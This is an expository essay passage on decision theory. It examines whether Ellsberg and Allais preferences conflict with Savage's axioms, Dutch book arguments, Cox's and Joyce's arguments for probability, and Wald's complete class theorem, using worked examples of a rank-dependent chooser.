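Gustafsson argues that they aren't, using the same tree that he used against Allais preferences. Toss a fair coin. On heads, you hold the bet on black and can pay a little to swap it for the bet on red. On tails, you hold the bet on "red or yellow" and can pay a little to swap it for the bet on "black or yellow". If you make Ellsberg's choices, you will pay either way. The table shows which side of the coin wins you $100, depending on the ball:

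| Ball | If you never swap | If you always swap |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Tails | Heads |
| Black | Heads | Tails |
| Yellow | Tails | Tails |

Both plans give you an even chance of $100 whichever colour you draw, so paying has not improved your overall chances. The argument needs no probability for black, only a coin that you regard as fair, which the second participant in the forum discussion said was enough. As with Allais preferences, a resolute chooser can refuse both swaps, and Gustafsson needs separability to fault that person.

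Some people who make these choices may not violate the axioms. They may suspect that the experimenter fills the urn after hearing the bet, putting in few black balls if they bet on black and few yellow ones if they bet on "red or yellow". Their choice of bet would then change the odds, as the switch might have changed the die, and the calculation above wouldn't apply because it assumed the same probabilities for every bet. An experimenter can rule this out by sealing the urn before explaining the bets.

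The main argument for the choices is that the probabilities of red and black rest on different evidence. You know that a third of the balls are red because somebody counted them. If you also give black a probability of one-third, it is only because you have no reason to favour black over yellow. *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities* (Zappia, 2021) explains recent critics' objection that a single set of probabilities can't distinguish a figure based on good data from one based on ignorance.

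A defender of Savage can answer that the difference appears when new evidence arrives. Suppose you consider every number of black balls from 0 to 60 equally likely, and you draw a black ball and put it back. Your probability that the next ball will be black rises from 33% to about 45%. Drawing a red ball would have left your probability of red at 33%, because you already knew how many red balls there were. So the theory does represent how firmly you hold a probability, but it doesn't allow that firmness to affect a single bet when you will learn nothing before the draw. The critic thinks it should, and the defender needs an argument against this that doesn't simply restate the sure-thing principle.

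Savage seems to have found this harder to settle than Allais's problem, where he had called his own choice an error and corrected it. Zappia reports from his letters that he never denied deliberately violating his own axioms when faced with Ellsberg's urns, even in private exchanges with his mentor Bruno de Finetti. Savage published no proper analysis of Ellsberg's problem. In his letters he was willing to consider a more realistic set of axioms, but only if his critics worked one out in detail, which Ellsberg and the economist William Fellner were unable to do. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory is the kind of alternative he was asking for, though it came 18 years after his death. This history weakens Savage's claim that people readily accept the sure-thing principle, though it doesn't prove that Ellsberg's choices are rational.

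### Probabilities without independence

Allais's and Ellsberg's choices both violate the sure-thing principle, but only Ellsberg's are inconsistent with having probabilities. Mark Machina and David Schmeidler explained the difference in *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability* (1992). They dropped the sure-thing principle from Savage's axioms and strengthened the axiom that the size of the prize doesn't affect which event a person would rather bet on.

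Their new condition concerns two events that can't both occur and two prizes, one better than the other. Suppose a person would rather have the better prize on the first event and the worse prize on the second than the other way round. Then they must also prefer to have the better prize on the first event when the two prizes are replaced by any other such pair, whatever they would receive if neither event occurred.

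Ellsberg's choices violate this condition. Let the events be red and black, and the prizes $100 and nothing. The person prefers to have the $100 on red when yellow pays nothing, but on black when yellow also pays $100.

The condition doesn't apply to Allais's choices because it concerns only exchanges of two prizes between two sets of tickets, where a person's preference depends only on which event they think more likely. Gamble 2 replaces the $1 million in gamble 1 with nothing on one ticket and with $5 million on ten others, so the choice depends on how the person weighs a loss against a gain.

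Machina and Schmeidler proved that a person who satisfies their axioms has exactly one set of probabilities. The person uses these probabilities to turn each act into a lottery and ranks the lotteries by some continuous rule that respects stochastic dominance. The rule can be expected utility or Buchak's formula with r(p) = p². Someone who follows Buchak's formula, gives each ticket a 1% chance and chooses gambles 1 and 4 satisfies all of their axioms.

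For anyone who already has probabilities, the new condition is hard to reject. If red has a 40% chance and black 20%, putting the better prize on red gives a better chance of winning it than putting it on black, whatever yellow pays. This argument doesn't persuade someone who makes Ellsberg's choices, because they deny having a probability for black. To show that they should have one, we would need an argument such as Gustafsson's coin toss, and we would have to accept its assumptions.

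The theorem does remove one reason for thinking that Bayesian probability and independence must be accepted or rejected together. A person with Allais preferences can give rain a probability of 30%, revise it by the usual rules when the forecast changes, and accept any fair measurement of it with coins. The person with r(p) = p² who turned down a free test had first worked out correctly how each result would change their probabilities. They differ from an expected utility maximiser only in how they use their probabilities to choose. An argument that people's beliefs should obey the laws of probability therefore doesn't by itself show that their preferences should satisfy independence.

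## Do Dutch book arguments and other Bayesian theorems assume something like independence?

Savage's argument for Bayesian probability begins with axioms about preferences. Several other well-known arguments begin instead with the prices at which a person would bet, rules for reasoning, the accuracy of beliefs, or a statistician's expected losses. If one of them led to expected utility without assuming anything like independence, people who make the Allais choices would need a new answer to it. So we need to know each argument's conclusion and how it combines one risk with another.

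### A book against three prices

A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable to a person but together guarantee them a loss. The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in a 1926 essay, and de Finetti built a theory of probability on it in the 1930s. Skyrms explains in *Coherence* that de Finetti took your probability for an event to be the value you place on a contract that pays one pound of gold if the event happens and nothing otherwise. A contract that pays $1 works just as well.

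Take the person in the previous section whose numbers for a three-horse race broke the rules of probability. Suppose they will buy or sell $1 tickets on horse A, on horse B and on "A or B" at 50, 20 and 60 cents. A bookmaker sells them the tickets on A and on B for 70 cents in all, and buys from them a ticket on "A or B" for 60 cents. They are 10 cents down before the race starts, and the race can't change that:

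| Winner | They receive | They pay out | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | $1 | −$0.10 |
| B | $1 | $1 | −$0.10 |
| C | $0 | $0 | −$0.10 |

If their price for "A or B" had been 80 cents, the bookmaker would have reversed all three trades and again made 10 cents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes similar bets against people whose prices break the other laws of probability. For example, someone who prices a ticket on a logical truth at 95 cents will sell it for that and then have to pay $1. According to the Dutch book theorem, if a person's prices violate any law of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees one side a loss.

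Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955. If the prices obey the laws of probability, each ticket's average payoff, calculated with the prices as probabilities, equals its price. Every trade then has an average gain of zero. Any finite set of trades therefore also has an average gain of zero, so it can't lose money in every case.

### One price for buying and selling

The Dutch book theorem is about prices, and a person who is 50% confident that it will rain needn't price a ticket that pays £1 if it rains at 50p. *Probabilism*, a set of course notes, gives the usual link between confidence and price. If your degree of belief in rain is x, the ticket has an average payoff of x × £1 + (1 − x) × £0 = £x, which suggests that you should pay up to £x for it. This step values a bet by its average payoff, and Buchak's theory denies that everyone must value bets that way.

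Suppose someone has r(p) = p², values every dollar equally, and gives an event E a probability of one half. If they buy a $1 ticket on E at price b, they get at least −b, with a ½ chance of $1 more. They value the purchase at ¼ − b, so they will pay at most 25 cents. If they sell such a ticket at price s, they get at least s − 1, with a ½ chance of $1 more. They value the sale at s − ¾, so they want at least 75 cents. The same prices apply to a ticket on not-E.

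Their buying prices for E and not-E add up to 50 cents and their selling prices to $1.50, although probabilities would have to add up to 1. Yet a bookmaker can't profit. A bookmaker who sells them both tickets collects 50 cents and pays out $1, and one who buys both tickets from them pays $1.50 and collects $1.

No other set of bets would guarantee this person a loss either. Because p² is never greater than p, they never value a bet at more than its average payoff. Any bet they accept on its own therefore has an average gain of at least zero by their own probabilities. So does any collection of such bets, which means it can't produce a sure loss. The Dutch book theorem doesn't apply to this person because it assumes that anyone who names a price will trade in either direction at that price.

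People who give improvements more weight than their probability are more vulnerable to a sure loss. Diecidue and Wakker (2002), in *Dutch books*, describe a roulette player who will stake $1 on any of the 37 numbers for a return of $36 if it comes up. Backing every number costs $37 and returns $36. If the player values every dollar equally, each bet looks attractive as long as r(1/37) is greater than 1/36, which requires only slightly overweighting long shots. But the player is certain to lose only if they place all 37 bets without considering them together.

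The philosopher Alan Hájek found another gap in the argument. Prices that violate the laws of probability also make a sure gain possible, because someone could reverse every trade in the Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he repairs the argument by assuming that people should accept any bet that is fair or favourable. If that means any bet with an average gain of zero or more by the person's own degrees of belief, the repaired argument explicitly requires people to judge bets by their average gain. The person with r(p) = p² violates this requirement whenever they refuse to pay 30 cents for a ticket on E.

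Even someone who judges bets by their average payoff may have good reason to quote prices that differ from their beliefs. Suppose a bookmaker thinks two teams are equally likely to win but knows that each team's fans will pay 60 cents for a $1 ticket on their own side. She sells one ticket to each group, takes in $1.20 and pays out $1 whichever team wins. She has made no mistake, even though her prices imply probabilities that add up to 120%.

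An oddsmaker who doesn't revise the odds by the rule of conditional probability when news arrives can suffer a sure loss. But Border and Segal (1994) argue in *Dutch Books and Conditional Probability* that if we treat setting odds as a game against bettors, the odds in equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, may still depart from the rule. In *Coherent Odds and Subjective Probability*, they conclude that the rates people announce when they act strategically are prices for lottery tickets, and that we shouldn't read them as probabilities. This weakens the Dutch book argument as an argument about belief, but it doesn't concern caution about risk, so it neither helps nor harms the case for the Allais choices.

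### Are two fair bets fair together?

The argument also needs a rule for combining bets. According to the package principle, as *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) states it, someone who ought to pay X for one bet and Y for another ought to pay X + Y for both. The philosopher Frederic Schick criticised this assumption in 1986. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, locates the problem in a pair of equations. Write V for the value a person places on a ticket or a set of tickets. To convict the person with the three prices of inconsistency, we need

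V(ticket on A) + V(ticket on B) = V(both tickets together) = V(ticket on "A or B").

The second equation is hard to deny, because only one horse can win and so the two tickets together pay exactly what the single ticket pays. Ramsey thought it absurd for someone's choice to depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him", and a person who valued the same payoffs differently under two descriptions would be making that mistake. The first equation, though, compares two different things, the tickets valued separately and the tickets held together.

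A person can therefore keep the three prices and avoid the loss. They value the ticket on A at 50 cents and the ticket on B at 20 cents when each is offered alone, but value the two together at 60 cents. *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* notes that someone who cares about the net result of all their transactions has no clear reason to make all three trades.

Armendt gives an everyday case in which the first equation fails. You have $2, the bus costs $1 and a taxi costs $6. You would stake $1 on a die showing six for the chance to win $6, and you would make the same bet on five. But you wouldn't make both bets, because if you lost both you would have to walk home.

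For the cautious person, the equation fails in the other direction. Suppose someone offers them a ticket that pays $1 if E and another that pays $1 if not-E, at 30 cents each.

| Purchase | Result | Value to them |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on E | Gain 70 cents or lose 30 | −5 cents |
| Ticket on not-E | Gain 70 cents or lose 30 | −5 cents |
| Both tickets | Gain 40 cents for certain | 40 cents |

If they judge the tickets one at a time, they refuse both and forgo a sure 40 cents, but they accept the tickets when they judge them as a package.

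They can also accept when the offers come one at a time, provided they know that both will come before anyone learns whether E has happened. Once they hold the ticket on E, they value the other ticket at 75 cents, because it turns a gamble into a sure dollar. They foresee buying it for 30 cents, so they buy the first one. Unlike in the spinner pump, no chance event comes between the two choices, so their later preference agrees with their plan.

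A person who values bets this way has to keep track of everything they hold, because the value of a ticket depends on their other tickets. The ticket on E is worth 25 cents to them by itself, but 75 cents if they already hold the ticket on not-E. Price is therefore a poor measure of their belief, since buying the ticket on not-E hasn't made them think E is three times as likely.

Armendt defends the Dutch book as a vivid illustration of inconsistent valuation, not as a forecast that anyone will lose money. He replies to Schick that when people refuse to add the values of bets, it is mostly because combined losses weigh more heavily with them. Such people should also object to doubling the stake on a single bet. They therefore already reject an earlier assumption of the argument, that a person's odds reflect their beliefs and don't depend on the size of the stake.

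This reply works for the bus passenger. It doesn't work for the person with r(p) = p², who will pay up to 25 cents for a $1 ticket on E and up to $25 for a $100 ticket. Their odds are the same at every stake, but they still value the tickets on E and not-E more together than separately. Armendt accepts that his reply doesn't cover cases where bets are worth more together. He thinks convincing examples of these are harder to find and mentions only one, about broad insurance policies, but Buchak's theory provides a whole family of them.

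### How adding bets brings in independence

Diecidue and Wakker restate de Finetti's principle without a bookmaker or a sequence of offers. A book is a list of preferences, f₁ over g₁, f₂ over g₂ and so on, in which the preferred gambles together pay less in every state than the rejected ones together. They assume that a person has a complete and transitive ranking of gambles and a fair price for each, and that payoffs are in units of utility. They prove that such a person's preferences contain no book exactly when the person ranks gambles by expected value, using a single set of probabilities.

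They also show that avoiding a Dutch book amounts to meeting two conditions. The first is preferring a gamble that pays more in every state. The second is additivity, which requires that if f ≽ g, then f + h ≽ g + h for every gamble h, where f + h means holding both f and h.

The sure-thing principle is a special case of additivity. Suppose that gambles f and g pay the same if an event doesn't occur, and that h pays a fixed amount if it doesn't occur and nothing if it does. Adding h to both f and g replaces one shared result with another, and additivity requires the preference between them to stay the same. In Allais's problem, h is a loss of $1 million on tickets 12 to 100, and adding it turns gambles 1 and 2 into gambles 3 and 4.

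The Allais choices therefore produce a book in Diecidue and Wakker's sense. Here are the payoffs, in millions of dollars, if one draw settles all four gambles:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles 1 and 4 together (preferred) | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Gambles 2 and 3 together (rejected) | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The totals are the same in every column. Someone who would pay a little to swap gamble 2 for gamble 1, and a little to swap gamble 3 for gamble 4, would end up with less in every state after both swaps. But they formed each preference assuming they would hold only one gamble. If they held gambles 2 and 3 together and could see these totals, they would have no reason to pay for the exchange. To show that their preferences lead to a sure loss, we have to assume the package principle.

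The package principle is also harder to defend than independence. Samuelson could argue that the outcomes of a lottery can't complement each other because only one of them will occur. That argument doesn't apply to someone who holds two tickets, since one can pay out when the other loses. In another of Diecidue and Wakker's examples, someone prefers a sure $9 to a gamble that pays $20 on heads, and also to one that pays $20 on tails. These preferences form a book, because the person ends up with $18 when the two gambles on the same toss would have paid $20. Yet an expected utility maximiser who gets less utility from each extra dollar can have both preferences. Applied to money, the principle therefore rules out some preferences that satisfy independence.

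Defenders of the Dutch book argument usually reply that the stakes can be kept small. When the sums are small, an extra dollar is worth about as much as the last one, so an expected utility maximiser will come close to obeying the package principle. But shrinking the ticket on E to one cent doesn't help with the person who has r(p) = p². Considering the ticket by itself, that person would pay at most a quarter of a cent to buy it and demand at least three-quarters of a cent to sell it. Small stakes justify adding up the values of separate bets only for someone who already weights utilities by probabilities alone.

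Armendt considers measuring the payoffs in utility instead of dollars, which would remove the problem about money. This requires a theory of utility in which values add up. He grants that a persistent critic can then attack the axiom that makes them add up, and he names the sure-thing principle as the likely target in Savage's theory. With this defence, the Dutch book argument relies on the axiom that Allais disputed.

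Diecidue and Wakker show that we can also weaken the principle to fit a theory without independence. They exclude only books in which all the gambles rank the states in the same order, so none can make up for another's losses. This weaker principle, with the same background assumptions, characterises the rank-dependent theories. The person with r(p) = p² satisfies it. They value a $1 ticket on E at 25 cents, a $5 ticket on E at $1.25, and the two together at $1.50.

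That result extends a 1987 theory by the economist Menahem Yaari, in which utility is also linear in money and caution comes from how probabilities are weighted. Diecidue and Wakker credit Yaari with using hedging, in which one gamble offsets another, as a reason for such theories. They regard these theories mainly as descriptions of how people choose, not as advice. Still, the choice between the two principles depends on whether a rational person may care about hedging in units of utility, and an appeal to sure losses can't settle that for someone who evaluates the bets as a package.

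### Two arguments about belief alone

In 1946, the physicist Richard Cox published an argument for the rules of probability that doesn't involve betting. He assumed that we can represent degrees of belief by numbers, that belief in "A and B" depends only on belief in A and belief in B given A, and that belief in not-A depends only on belief in A. He also required that different ways of working out the same degree of belief give the same result.

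Let x be your belief in A, y your belief in B given A, and z your belief in C given both. If a function F combines two such numbers, you can work out your belief in "A and B and C" in two ways, and they must agree:

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).

If F is smooth and increasing, this means that F is multiplication on some scale. Together with the assumption about not-A, this lets us rescale the person's degrees of belief into probabilities. The proof also needs a rich enough supply of propositions, as the computer scientist Joseph Halpern showed in 1999 by constructing a finite counterexample.

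Cox's first assumption about "A and B" resembles independence because it builds the value of a whole from the values of its parts. But it concerns belief in propositions and doesn't restrict how a person values gambles, so someone who makes the Allais choices can accept it.

The theorem also leaves open which scale to use when choosing. A die has a ½ chance of landing on an even number, and a ⅓ chance of showing six if the number is even. The squares of these chances, ¼ and 1/9, multiply to 1/36, which is the square of the ⅙ chance of a six. Squared probabilities therefore meet Cox's requirements as well as probabilities do, with belief in not-A given by (1 − √x)² when belief in A is x. We can turn them back into probabilities by taking square roots, but this doesn't give a person with r(p) = p² a reason to weight utilities by p instead of p².

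James Joyce, who also offered an explanation of the Allais choices, argued in 1998 that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability because they are then more accurate. One common measure of inaccuracy counts a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, and adds up the squared distances between these values and the person's degrees of belief. Suppose someone believes E to degree 0.25 and not-E to degree 0.25. Whichever is true, their inaccuracy is

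(1 − 0.25)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.625.

If they had believed each to degree 0.5, it would have been 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 in either case, so the second pair of beliefs is closer to the truth whatever happens. On this measure, any set of beliefs that violates the laws of probability has a rival that is closer to the truth in every case, and no set that obeys them has such a rival.

The argument compares beliefs case by case without averaging across the cases, so it needs no counterpart of independence for gambles. One could object to this way of measuring accuracy, or to adding up the errors on different propositions, but neither objection is related to Allais. The argument also doesn't count against the cautious person in the betting example, who would pay only 25 cents for a ticket on either E or not-E but believes each to degree 0.5.

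This difference between price and belief matters if we pay people according to their accuracy. Nau's *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability* uses a general version of de Finetti's theorem to prove results about scoring rules, which penalise people for the distance between their stated probabilities and what happens. Suppose a person with r(p) = p² thinks a theory is 70% likely to be true. If they state a probability q, they pay (1 − q)² dollars if the theory is true and q² dollars if it is false.

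If the cautious person states their actual belief of 70%, they will pay either 9 cents or 49 cents, which they value at −0.49 + 0.49 × 0.40, or a loss of about 29 cents. Stating 50% costs 25 cents either way, so they state 50%. Someone with the same belief who went by the average penalty would state 70% and expect to pay 21 cents, but the cautious person prefers the guaranteed penalty. Their answer obeys the laws of probability, so a test for violations wouldn't reveal that it differs from what they believe.

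Some later arguments about how people should revise their beliefs compare rules for doing so by expected accuracy, which means averaging across cases. Someone who denies that rational people must average when choosing between gambles can ask why they must do so when choosing a rule for revising their beliefs. Joyce's argument doesn't raise this question because it relies on dominance.

### Wald's expected losses

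In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald studied rules for choosing an action after each possible result of an experiment. He assumed that we know how likely each result is in each possible state of the world, but not which state is actual. He evaluated each rule by its expected loss in each state.

Suppose a farmer's seeds belong to one of two strains, and each strain needs a different treatment. A test identifies either strain correctly 70% of the time. Using the wrong treatment costs $100. A third treatment works for both strains but costs $40.

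| Rule | Expected loss with strain 1 | Expected loss with strain 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always treat for strain 1 | $0 | $100 |
| Always treat for strain 2 | $100 | $0 |
| Follow the test | $30 | $30 |
| Always use the third treatment | $40 | $40 |

In Wald's sense, one rule dominates another if its expected loss is no higher in any state and lower in at least one, so following the test dominates the third treatment. Wald's complete class theorem, in its simplest form, establishes that with finitely many states and under some technical conditions, every undominated rule has the lowest average expected loss for some assignment of probabilities to the states. For example, following the test is best for a farmer who gives strain 1 a probability between 30% and 70%. The third treatment isn't best for any probability of strain 1.

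To see why the theorem holds, we can plot each rule as a point whose coordinates are its expected losses under strain 1 and strain 2. If the farmer tosses a coin to choose between two rules, the result is a point halfway between them. The points the farmer can reach therefore form a shape without dents, and the undominated ones lie on its lower left edge. At each of these points, a straight line touches the shape without cutting into it, and the slope of the line gives the probabilities.

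This argument for Bayesian decisions assumes more than dominance, because the table contains expected losses. It assumes that the farmer should value a known 30% chance of losing $100 at its average, a loss of $30. A farmer with r(p) = p² who values every dollar equally sees following the test as a sure loss of $100 with a 70% chance of getting it back. They value that at −100 + 0.49 × 100, or a loss of $51, and would rather pay $40 for the third treatment. If the test is wrong, paying leaves them better off, so following the test doesn't dominate their choice once the states include the test's errors.

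We could restate the problem this way, with separate states for a correct and an incorrect test. The third treatment would then be undominated, so by the theorem some probabilities would make it best, such as an equal probability for each combination of strain and test result. But these probabilities would not represent what the farmer believes, because they would give the test a 50% chance of being wrong and the farmer knows that the chance is 30%.

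Wald's theorem assumes expected utility for known chances, which the Allais choices violate. For someone who accepts that assumption, the theorem extends averaging from those chances to the unknown state, but it supplies probabilities for only one problem at a time. A person who always chose the rule with the smallest worst-case expected loss could pick an undominated rule in every problem, yet need different probabilities for the same events to justify each choice. The theorem therefore doesn't require a person to have a single set of beliefs across problems.

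The table compares these results with Savage's theorem and with Machina and Schmeidler's, which dropped his sure-thing principle.

| Theorem | Conclusion | Counterpart of independence | Does the Allais objection apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Finetti's Dutch book theorem | Betting prices that violate the laws of probability allow a sure loss | The package principle, which the argument needs in addition to a single price for buying and selling | Yes, to the package principle, but not to the conclusion about belief |
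| Cox's theorem | We can rescale degrees of belief into probabilities | None for gambles | No |
| Joyce's accuracy argument | Beliefs that violate the laws of probability are less accurate than some alternative, whatever is true | None for gambles | No |
| Wald's complete class theorem | Every undominated rule has the lowest average expected loss for some probabilities | The use of expected loss for known chances | Yes |
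| Savage's theorem | A person has one set of probabilities and maximises expected utility | The sure-thing principle | Yes |
| Machina and Schmeidler's theorem | A person has one set of probabilities and respects stochastic dominance | Only a weaker condition on exchanging two prizes between events | No |
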